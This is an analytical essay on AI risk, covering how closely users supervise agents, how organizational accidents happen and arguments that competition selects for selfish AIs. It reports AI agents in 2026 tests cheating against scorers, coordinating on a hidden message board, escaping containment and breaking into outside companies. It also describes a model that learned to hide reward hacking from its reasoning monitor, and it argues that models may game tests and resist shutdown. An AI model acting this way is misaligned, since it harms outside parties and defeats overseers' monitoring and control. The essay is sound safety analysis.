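*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports how closely users check the company's coding agent. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. This fits the story of growing dependence on AI, and convenience alone could easily explain it. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had apparently moved from approving every action to watching for problems, which may work well as long as they can recognize them.

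Problems may become harder to recognize as AIs improve. Many early failures on the Remote Labor Index were obvious, such as empty files and videos that stopped halfway. But in July, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own 3D model, which was malformed. A client would have had to open the 3D model to notice the problem.

Companies could use AIs to do the checking, but the Center for AI Safety tried this and got poor results. Its automated judge's verdicts matched those of human evaluators on the older models that researchers had used to calibrate it. But it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25 percent. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so such a judge might help a company choose between AIs. A company that relied on it to approve their work would accept many bad results.

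There is better evidence for skill loss, though only for particular skills. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had started using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomized trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

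Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with a standard chatbot solved more problems, but later scored 17 percent lower on an exam without it than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Neither the doctors nor the students were under much pressure from rivals, which supports the view that convenience alone can weaken skills. The Turkish result also suggests developers could prevent some of the loss, although a company may find it harder to sell an assistant that withholds answers.

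The effects found in both studies are still far from enfeeblement in the overview's sense. A hospital can retrain its doctors unless the whole profession has forgotten how to work without AI.

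## Accidents that happen without competition

An AI developer with no rivals could still cause a catastrophe by accident, so Hendrycks and colleagues treat organizational risk separately from the AI race in the 2023 overview. If they are right, ending the race would still leave a serious danger, and safety would depend heavily on how developers run their own work. In one of their examples, OpenAI researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text when they accidentally reversed the sign of its reward. The model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped it.

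### Challenger, Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk

The overview's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart about 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986 and killed all seven people on board. Hendrycks and colleagues say NASA had no urgent need to beat anyone, because the space race with the Soviet Union had largely ended. They blame a culture that put the pace of launches before safety.

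The Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster for President Reagan, found that rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. The commission concluded that the managers did this "to accommodate a major customer". It also described relentless pressure on NASA to fly more often. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and was planning 24 a year by 1990.

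Some of this pressure came from competition. NASA had promised a cheap and routine launch service, and satellite owners could choose Europe's Ariane rocket instead. Thiokol was the only supplier of the boosters, but NASA was considering a second.

Before the Challenger disaster, space shuttles had returned from earlier flights with damaged O-rings, and each time engineers and managers found reasons to consider the damage acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). By 1986, people could follow NASA's rules and still approve a dangerous launch. Vaughan rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to stay on schedule. But she thought pressure to produce had shaped what they considered normal, and she traced the disaster partly to "an environment of scarcity and competition".

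Challenger is therefore a poor example of an accident without competition. Chernobyl is a better one, since the Soviet plant had no competitor. In April 1986 its operators were preparing a safety test when a grid controller asked them to keep supplying electricity. The delay left the test to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The reactor also had design flaws that Soviet officials partly knew about but had not properly explained to the operators.

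The third example is the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute it to a procedural failure and poor maintenance. Military rivalry helps explain why the Soviet Union was producing anthrax, though it does not explain the poor maintenance.

Accidents and competition are therefore only partly separate, since accidents can happen without rivals but rivals often contribute to them. Even in the overview's own story about weak safety culture, executives overrule their chief risk officer, and one of them argues that competitors have done much less about safety. Ending a race would probably prevent some accidents caused by rushed decisions, but it would not fix flaws in a reactor's design.

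### Whether serious accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have serious accidents, however well people run them. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a maintenance tag covered lights that would have shown operators that an important valve was closed. Coupling is tight when one failure quickly causes another, leaving people little time to step in.

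A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department can last for weeks without doing much harm. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought these properties require opposite kinds of management. Operators need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but tight coupling requires them to follow central rules exactly. He did not think an organization could do both well, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

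Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disagreed. They studied "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. On a carrier, officers give the orders in routine operations, but even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the flight deck can stop a landing. This suggests that an organization can combine central rules with local judgment.

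In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found that there had been many near-accidents and that military organizations had often failed to learn from them. He mostly sided with Perrow, although no American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident.

Hendrycks and colleagues use both theories. They accept that accidents are inevitable in complex systems, so they want AI developers to focus on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes. They recommend studying near misses, expecting new kinds of failure and encouraging people to report mistakes, all habits they take from the Berkeley research. They also want a strong safety culture, in which everyone regards safety as a goal of their own work and can raise problems without fear of punishment.

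These habits may be harder to develop at an AI company than on a carrier. A carrier's crew practices the same landing thousands of times, while an AI developer replaces its models every few months and has little time to learn how each one fails. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that engineers understand nuclear reactors far better than anyone understands AI models.

### Layers of protection that fail together

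The overview recommends using psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model to contain accidents. Each layer of protection has holes, but a hazard gets through only if the holes in every layer line up. An AI company's layers might include outside testers, monitoring software, information security and a good safety culture.

How much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of three layers fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or once in 1,000. Now suppose a shared cause, such as a mistaken setting, turns off all three layers 1 percent of the time. Each layer still fails 10 percent of the time in total, so only a tenth of its failures come from the shared cause, but all three now fail together at least once in 100.

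| Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

The shared cause makes a complete failure about 11 times as likely with three layers and about 1,000 times as likely with five, because the extra layers don't protect against it. A company with five layers would gain much more from removing that cause than from adding a sixth layer.

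The calculation also assumes that layers fail by chance, but an AI agent can search for holes in them. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a one in 1,000 chance of getting through, at least one almost certainly would, and it might then tell the others how.

### When fixing one part makes the whole worse

In the textbook, Hendrycks attributes organizational risk to human factors and complex systems, and he gives complex systems a separate chapter. The chapter goes beyond the accidents that interested Perrow and describes how complex systems behave in general. One feature they have is emergence, which means the whole has properties that none of its parts has alone. For example, a traffic jam can move backward along a road while every car in it moves forward.

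Another feature is feedback. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when heavier trading made an algorithm sell faster in the Flash Crash, while a balancing loop counteracts it, as a thermostat does. Because of these loops, a small cause can have a large effect, and an effect may appear long after its cause or in another part of the system. Engineers who have tested every part separately may still not know how the whole system will behave. The chapter therefore favors making changes gradually and watching what happens, rather than trying to predict everything in advance.

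Feedback can also make a sensible fix backfire. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks and often revealed its plan in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalized it heavily for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Its reasoning then looked better but was much less useful for detecting cheating.

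### Safety scores that rise with capability

The overview also warns that work a company presents as safety research can mainly make its AIs more capable. Users prefer assistants that are smarter as well as more polite, so training a model to please them can make it better at planning and writing code. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a company exaggerates its commitment to safety, including by presenting such gains as safety progress. They want researchers to show that a method improves safety relative to general capabilities.

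In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024), CAIS researchers and colleagues tested how often this happens. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to combine them into one capabilities score per model. This score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the test scores. They then measured how closely it tracked the models' results on safety tests, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

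Many of the scores correlated strongly with model capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and similar for MT-Bench, which tests how well models follow instructions in conversation. A developer could raise either score just by building a more capable model. Correlations were weaker for tests of social bias and of resistance to deliberate manipulation. On WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were less safe, with a correlation of nearly −0.9.

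A safety test that correlates highly with capability is poor evidence that a company's safety research has achieved anything beyond what greater capability would have brought. The test still has some value, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the reason.

The models in that study are now old, and its exact correlations may not hold for current ones, but its main recommendation led to better tests. In 2025 CAIS and Scale AI released MASK, an honesty test announced alongside *Superintelligence Strategy*. The test first establishes what a model believes and then gives it a reason to lie, which separates honesty from knowledge. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. More worryingly, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models have cheated on tasks in more complex ways as they have become more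 capable.

### The tests that reached real companies in 2026

That observation came from OpenAI's investigation of its most serious accident. In July 2026 its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Three outside researchers investigated, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

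The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. METR concluded that their main goal was to learn how the automated scorer worked. They already had correct answers but expected the scorer to reject any obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The test was partly at fault. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed kept working and looked for other ways.

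OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before the attack.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not recognize the board's existence or importance |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
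| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal server | OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The failures in May and June need different remedies. Better communication might have helped in May, when one team had information that others needed, but in June the right people were looking at the right test and misjudged the danger. The last alert came eight days after agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems and three days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

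Layers of protection can fail together. OpenAI's decision to treat these tests as internal research removed several at once. OpenAI instructs the models it provides to customers to stay within bounds, has another model review risky actions, and blocks dangerous requests. It used none of these protections in the tests because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Its software for monitoring models' written reasoning also did not cover the tests, though it covered much of the company's training and internal coding work.

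OpenAI says its normal product setup can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure in such a test. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both estimates are plausible, but OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for, and the next accident may look different.

OpenAI's agents also behaved much like the textbook's complex systems. As more agents found the board, it held more useful information, which gave others more reason to join. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and together they achieved things that no single agent could have. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an approved tool, and it believes this training taught some of them to cooperate where they did not have permission to.

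In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a test environment that another company ran. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Claude mistook the real systems it found for parts of the exercise.

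The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover any of them until late July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. If each incident involved a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would probably have missed all three, with only about a 2 percent chance of including one. When Anthropic reviewed every run, it found all three within about a day and suspended its hacking tests.

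In a fourth incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. Correct settings would have prevented Anthropic's first three incidents, but not this one.

All of these accidents happened during work meant to make AI safer, just as the Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test. Hendrycks and colleagues had compared research that deliberately brings out an AI's dangerous abilities to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and considered such research prudent only with strict safety procedures. Companies need these tests to learn what their models can do, so the remedy is stronger containment and closer monitoring rather than less testing.

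### How much haste contributed

OpenAI does not discuss in either of its accounts whether hurry or competition contributed to the attack. The best evidence that they did is the restart on July 7, two days after responders discovered that agents had taken control of a server. A company in less of a hurry might have found out how the agents had cooperated before restarting. OpenAI also says that the measures it took afterward, which included pausing some training, brought significant costs and delays to its research.

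Other facts suggest that haste was not the cause. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that led the attack, so no launch depended directly on it. Staff had tested the isolated environment, and the agents got out through previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic's contractor could have chosen a wrong setting even without time pressure. In September, after OpenAI had slowed down and tightened its controls, another of its internal models evaded its safeguards and reached the internet. That fits Perrow's view that even careful people will have accidents with such systems.

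Rivalry may even have helped in one respect, since a competitor's disclosure of its own failure led Anthropic to find its incidents. Aviation became safer partly through this kind of sharing, but companies will be less willing to disclose failures if they expect rivals to exploit them.

The outside investigators could not determine how much haste mattered. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These left out how well the company's safeguards worked, how well it investigated and planned its remedies, and how the behavior arose in training. The investigators spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable. They reported that OpenAI was forthcoming and had not removed anything important to their conclusions without saying so, but acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies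 from inviting investigators had influenced some of their editing.

METR has called for fuller investigations that trace such behavior to its causes in training and check whether a company's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks these investigations could take weeks or months. By the end of August, Anthropic was still reviewing its incidents and planning an independent review with METR, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Anthropic had already decided to resume testing, with 150 product engineers temporarily assigned mainly to security and new rules for outside testers.

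To judge the role of haste, investigators would need to know who approved OpenAI's restart on July 7, what that person knew about the earlier warnings, and whether anyone was waiting for the results.

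## Earlier arguments that competition selects against human values

A well-run company can prevent many accidents, but it can't control which AIs spread through the economy. Hendrycks thinks natural selection may largely determine which ones do, and that it may favor AIs that harm people. Other writers had made related arguments since 1863, first about steam engines and later about space colonists, copied brains and companies. They disagree about what competition selects, how bad the result would be and what could stop it.

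### Machines that people breed

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines had developed from levers and wedges to steamships far faster than animals had evolved, and that people were now giving them the ability to regulate themselves. He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would probably treat people well, because they would need people to repair them. He still called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, people were already the machines' servants.

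Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) answers the objection that machines neither reproduce nor compete. Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that the novel reuses the letter's argument. Red clover needs bumblebees to reproduce, yet nobody denies that it reproduces, and people could help machines reproduce in the same way. People also compete on the machines' behalf, since anyone who fails to adopt better ones falls behind. This point about competition is already close to the Center for AI Safety's comparison with hand weavers and industrial looms.

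It is hard to tell how seriously Butler, a satirist, meant any of this, but readers in computing took it seriously. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* when he said we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

### A race to the next star

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson considered how selection would act on the values of space colonists. He assumed that colonists want different things, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, so whoever reaches a system first gets it.

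Suppose suitable stars are 10 light-years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light. One group stays 80 years at each star before sending out new ships, so it advances 10 light-years per century. Another stays only 30 years and advances twice as fast. After 10,000 years, the first group could have reached stars 1,000 light-years away and the second 2,000. The slower group could have reached at most an eighth as much space as the faster one, and it would have arrived second almost everywhere. If some colonists move on quickly for any reason, their descendants make up the frontier, even if none of them prefers haste to a settled life for its own sake.

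In Hanson's model, colonies at the frontier grow quickly and put their resources into launching ships, most of which die on the way. On average, only one ship from each colony founds a new one. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He wanted to explain why astronomers see no aliens, and in his model a region can look empty after the colonists have passed through.

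This selection takes many generations. *Space races*, a later paper on fast settlement, points out that colonists who make very long jumps would go through few generations, so competition might affect them differently. Selection at the frontier also acts on what colonists do, whatever their reasons. A group that ultimately wanted to create happy lives could therefore expand at full speed and build its civilization later. Its values might survive, but only if its descendants still held them when it was time to stop expanding.

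In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Hanson (2003) had set a demanding standard for that coordination, writing in a mailing-list post that nobody could take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe.

### Wages for minds that can be copied

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson considered how competition would affect ems, or emulations, a kind of worker that does not exist yet. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Once an em exists, its owner can copy it almost for free.

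Suppose the hardware to run one em costs $2 an hour, and employers will pay a total of $100,000 an hour for a certain kind of work, however many ems do it.

| Copies at work | Hourly wage | Left after paying for hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | $98 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $8 |
| 50,000 | $2 | $0 |

As long as the wage is above $2, someone can profit by making another copy, so the wage falls until it covers only the hardware. This would happen even if most ems refused to be copied, as long as one equally good worker agreed. Greater demand would increase the number of copies without raising wages for long. A human who needs $10 an hour for food and rent could not live on this work.

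Competition would also reduce leisure. An em that rests two hours in every ten needs $2.50 per working hour to pay for its hardware, while one that rests one hour needs about $2.22. Employers would prefer the second unless the extra rest improved the first one's work.

Hanson does not think this would be a terrible world. Ems need no food and never have to be in pain, and a pleasant virtual home costs very little to simulate. Most ems would be copies of a few unusually productive people. They would work hard and, he expects, mostly find their lives worth living. Humans who owned part of the economy could retire on its very fast growth, although those without property, insurance or charity might starve. Hanson says he is trying to predict this world, not recommend it.

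Hanson usefully challenges the assumption that workers living at subsistence must be miserable. His view is most convincing if the workers are conscious and remain recognizably human. His wage argument applies to any worker that an owner can copy cheaply, including an AI agent, but the comfort he finds in the ems' happy lives may not apply to all such workers.

### When joy becomes a competitive disadvantage

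In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how competition could change minds themselves, and argues that evolution does not naturally lead toward what we value. Music, humor, play and romance may have helped our ancestors win mates and allies, partly because they show off abilities that are hard to fake. If future minds could test each other's abilities more easily, these activities might become a waste of resources.

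Suppose two agents start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other spends a tenth of its earnings on music and play and so grows by 9 percent. The first is about 2.5 times as rich as the second after 100 years and nearly 100 times as rich after 500. But after 100 years the second is already thousands of times richer than when it started. It loses what it values only if the first can outbid it for something scarce, such as land, or take its property by force. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on scarcity or conflict as well as different growth rates.

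Nick Bostrom describes a possible future in which uploaded minds might hand more and more of their thinking to specialized modules that do each task better than they can. If consciousness turned out to be an inefficient way to organize the work, the result could be a very productive economy with nobody in it to enjoy anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compared such a society to a Disneyland without children.

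Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order in which one decision-making agency at the top can prevent threats to its own position and solve global coordination problems. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. The singleton could tax or restrict agents that had given up the things we value, so that agents that kept those things could still compete. It would have to exist before the agents it needed to restrain became too powerful to control. A bad singleton might last forever, so the remedy could be worse than a slow loss of music and play.

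### Moloch and the multipolar trap

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, extended the argument to nearly every kind of competition. Moloch is a god associated with child sacrifice, and in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* he stands for what is inhuman in modern civilization. Alexander uses the name for any system that people can't leave even if they all hate it. In what he calls a multipolar trap, competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value. Those who do so prosper, and the rest copy them or disappear. Once all the remaining competitors have made the same sacrifice, none has an advantage and all are worse off than before.

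In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. A filter that prevents this pollution costs $300 a month. If everyone uses filters, each farm earns $700, and if nobody does, each earns nothing. A farmer who switches a filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to the added pollution, while the other 999 farmers lose a total of $999. Once 400 farmers have switched off their filters, they earn $600 each, less than if everyone had kept using them, and the remaining 600 farmers earn $300 each. A voluntary agreement to use filters fails because the farmers face a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players.

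Other examples in the essay are closer to natural selection. In one, rats on an island make art until food runs short, and then rats that only eat and breed replace them. Some examples involve no selection at all. In an imaginary country, people give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day because everyone must kill anyone who refuses, and the expectation that others will obey is enough to keep this going.

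Alexander names four limits that have so far kept competition from destroying everything people value:

- Surplus resources let people do things that don't help them compete.
- Physical limits matter. Even a cruel employer has to let workers eat and sleep.
- Companies compete for customers and politicians for voters, so they often have to give people what they want.
- Governments, customs and other forms of coordination can punish those who defect.

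He fears that technology will weaken the first three. Copyable minds could multiply until they use up any surplus, machines do not need sleep, and businesses have less reason to please people once the economy no longer needs them as workers or customers. That leaves coordination, but *Notes From Moloch* quotes his warning that perfect central coordination risks producing a Stalin. He hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition.

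*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that people would escape many traps if they were 95 percent selfish instead of completely selfish. Whether they would depends on the size of the gains and losses. If being 95 percent selfish means valuing a neighbor's dollar at 5 cents, a fish farmer would still gain $299 by switching off the filter and would count the loss to others as only about $50. To keep the filter on, the farmer would have to value a neighbor's dollar at about 30 cents. A little generosity may achieve more if it makes people willing to punish those who cheat.

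Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, argues that despair about such traps comes from treating ordinary life as perfect competition, in which anyone who refuses to make a sacrifice immediately loses to someone who makes it. Real competitors usually have some slack. This is a strong reply about the present, but Alexander fears that AI will bring competition closer to perfect.

### From competing minds to trained models

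Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, applied the argument to machine learning in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He describes two failures, neither of which requires a population of machines that reproduce.

Machine learning is good at achieving what developers can measure, which is often a substitute for what people want. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, or to persuade people than to help them see the truth. As these systems take over more of society, the measurements keep improving while people gradually lose the ability to understand or correct what is happening.

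In the second failure, training acts as selection. Developers try out a huge number of possible model behaviors and keep those that score well. Some models may seek influence, and performing well while people are watching would help them gain it. Tests could then favor the models best at passing them. Christiano worries that many such systems could fail at once during a crisis, such as a war, when people could no longer take back control.

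*Moloch's Bargain*, a 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou, tested something close to the first failure by training language models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3 percent, while deceptive marketing rose by 14 percent. The audiences were also language models, so the experiment is better evidence of what such training rewards than of how often real customers would be fooled. A Language Log post of the same name traces the paper's title to Alexander's essay.

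In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, tells the story of a "Production Web" in which competing companies automate until nobody can regulate them, much as they do in the 2023 overview's "Autonomous Economy". Their production eventually uses up resources that people need to live, such as drinking water and oxygen. No particular AI starts this, and if one company refused to take part, another would take its place. Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic" because replacing the participants barely changes the result.

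Critch therefore thinks that making each AI obey its owner would not be enough. Christiano disagreed in the discussion below the essay. He argued that AIs that really served their owners would warn them of the danger and help them avoid it, since no shareholder wants to suffocate. Critch replies to this kind of objection that owners may see the danger and still be unable to stop together. They mainly disagree about how far good AI advisers would improve people's ability to make and keep agreements, which nobody has yet tested on anything like the scale of Critch's story.

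### What is selected, and who could stop it

| Author | What competition selects | How bad the outcome is | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Machines that people improve | Comfortable servitude | Destroying the machines |
| Hanson, on colonists | Values and strategies at the frontier | Much of the easily used wealth goes to expansion | Property rights or very strong coordination |
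| Hanson, on ems | Productive human minds | Poor but mostly worthwhile lives | Worldwide limits on copying |
| Bostrom | Minds and parts of minds | Possibly no joy or consciousness | A singleton |
| Alexander | Firms, states, customs and values | Loss of nearly everything people value | A superintelligence with human values |
| Christiano | Trained models | People lose control, slowly or suddenly | Better ways to train and check AIs |
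| Critch | Companies and ways of producing things | Possibly extinction | Regulation and coordination across industries |

Christiano and Critch propose different remedies largely because they think selection happens in different places. Christiano's remedy can begin inside one company, since a developer can change a training method without anyone else's permission. If selection takes place between companies, as Critch believes, a careful developer may lose customers. Both could be right, since a company's methods determine which models it produces, and the market then affects which of them spread.

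Some of these authors clearly influenced one another. Hanson thanked Bostrom for comments on his 1998 paper, and a version of Alexander's essay opens by listing *Superintelligence* among his reading that month. Hendrycks draws most explicitly on evolutionary theory. He takes his conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin, cites Richard Dawkins on the limits of altruism, and uses the Price equation, which describes how traits change in frequency, to argue that selection does not require genes. His account of companies handing over control resembles Critch's, and his account of power-seeking AIs resembles Christiano's, but he may not have taken the ideas from them, since people who start from competition and automation could reach these conclusions independently.

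Hendrycks added a general argument that does not depend on how engineers build advanced AI. Hanson's argument assumed brain emulations and Christiano's assumed something like current machine learning, whereas Hendrycks assumes only that AIs vary, resemble earlier ones and spread at different rates. He compares this to predicting eclipses before anyone fully understood gravity. Bostrom worried mainly that minds would lose good traits that no longer helped them compete, while Hendrycks expects AIs to gain bad traits, such as deception and a drive for power, because those traits help them compete.

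## The argument that natural selection favors AIs over humans

Hendrycks rests his argument on two premises: natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and it may become a dominant force in AI development. If both are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

The paper's title makes a related claim, that AIs will outcompete people. Hendrycks expects people to lose to AIs in general in the competition for work and authority. AIs also compete with one another to be copied and used by people, and he expects selfish AIs to beat unselfish ones. His argument that people will lose relies partly on speed. Microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI might do 11 days' worth of thinking for each second a person thinks. That comparison holds only if everything else is equal, and one processor step does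 not do the same work as one signal from a neuron.

### What counts as selfish

In this argument, behavior is selfish if it spreads an AI's own information at others' expense. That information could be the AI's code, its parameters or habits that other AIs imitate. Hendrycks compares this to male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because a lioness without young cubs is more ready to mate. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last, because the lions carrying it would have fewer cubs of their own.

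The lions do not need to understand any of this, and neither would an AI. A chatbot that pleads with users not to turn it off may survive longer than one that doesn't, whether or not it feels anything.

This definition is broader than the everyday one. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but selfish on the information-centered view, because it shares much of its genetic information with the queen and its sisters and its death helps that information spread. Hendrycks also calls AIs selfish if they help other AIs but not humans. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures*, an online companion to his textbook, explains that individual organisms may help their relatives, but selection at the level of information has no similar mechanism and tends to produce selfish behavior.

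The broad definition makes the first premise easier to defend, because nearly any trait that spreads at others' expense counts as selfish. It also means a selfish AI may do little harm. An AI that wins customers by translating better than its rivals has spread at their expense, and most people would welcome that. The conclusion depends on whether AIs spread at humans' expense.

### What counts as natural

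Hendrycks argues that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is not useful here, even though people choose which AIs to build and keep, much as breeders choose dogs. Developers choose what will keep them competitive, which may differ from what they would choose without rivals. Hendrycks is willing to call it natural selection when a developer makes an AI more competitive, and on this view natural selection already drives nearly all industrial AI development. His second premise is therefore about how far competition overrides what people would prefer.

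Hendrycks describes a scenario, which he considers highly improbable, where competition would have little influence. A laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level AI, sells it cheaply enough to discourage rivals, and comes to dominate AI as Google dominates search. Its trustworthy researchers then decide what nearly all such AIs are like.

He supports the second premise with the history of AI, in which AIs became more capable at each step and people understood them less. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching more than 200 million moves a second, under rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing against itself, and its reasons for a move were much harder to see. Large language models learned arithmetic and programming from text, and their developers discovered some dangerous abilities only after release.

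This history is good evidence that developers will give up a safety property to get better performance. It is weaker evidence that rivals forced them to, because a researcher with no product to sell would probably also prefer the program that plays better chess.

Hendrycks says only that natural selection "may be" a dominant force. He opens his slides for a course on machine-learning safety with the stronger claim that advanced AIs "will be selfish" because natural selection "will dominate", but he returns to "may" when he states the premise. The cautious version is more plausible, though it supports only the conclusion that the most influential AIs may be selfish.

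### How AIs meet the Lewontin conditions

Natural selection occurs wherever Lewontin's three conditions hold together:

- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
- **Retention:** later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** different variants spread at different rates.

The conditions for natural selection don't require genes, so they can apply to languages, legal systems or musical genres. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Early browsers differed in speed and features, each new version kept most of the previous one, and users adopted some browsers much more widely than others. Internet Explorer lost its users even though Microsoft's monopoly had protected it, and Microsoft's next browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

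Reydon (2025) argues that people who take evolutionary theory into other fields borrow a general style of thinking rather than simply apply an accepted version of the theory. If browsers or AIs meet the conditions for natural selection, we can conclude that selection will occur among them, but not that the process will otherwise resemble the evolution of lions.

AIs seem likely to vary because hospitals, armies, advertising agencies and other users will each want an AI adapted to their own work. Variety is also useful because a group of different models usually makes fewer errors than a single model, and one flaw is less likely to disable all of them. AIs could lack the variation that natural selection requires if one became vastly more capable than the rest almost overnight, but Hendrycks expects many AIs to improve gradually.

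The retention condition is easy to satisfy. A developer can copy a model exactly, modify it, or train another model to imitate it. Even a developer who trains a model from scratch usually reuses data, designs and training methods that worked before. The condition would still hold if AIs changed very fast, as long as each version resembled the one before it.

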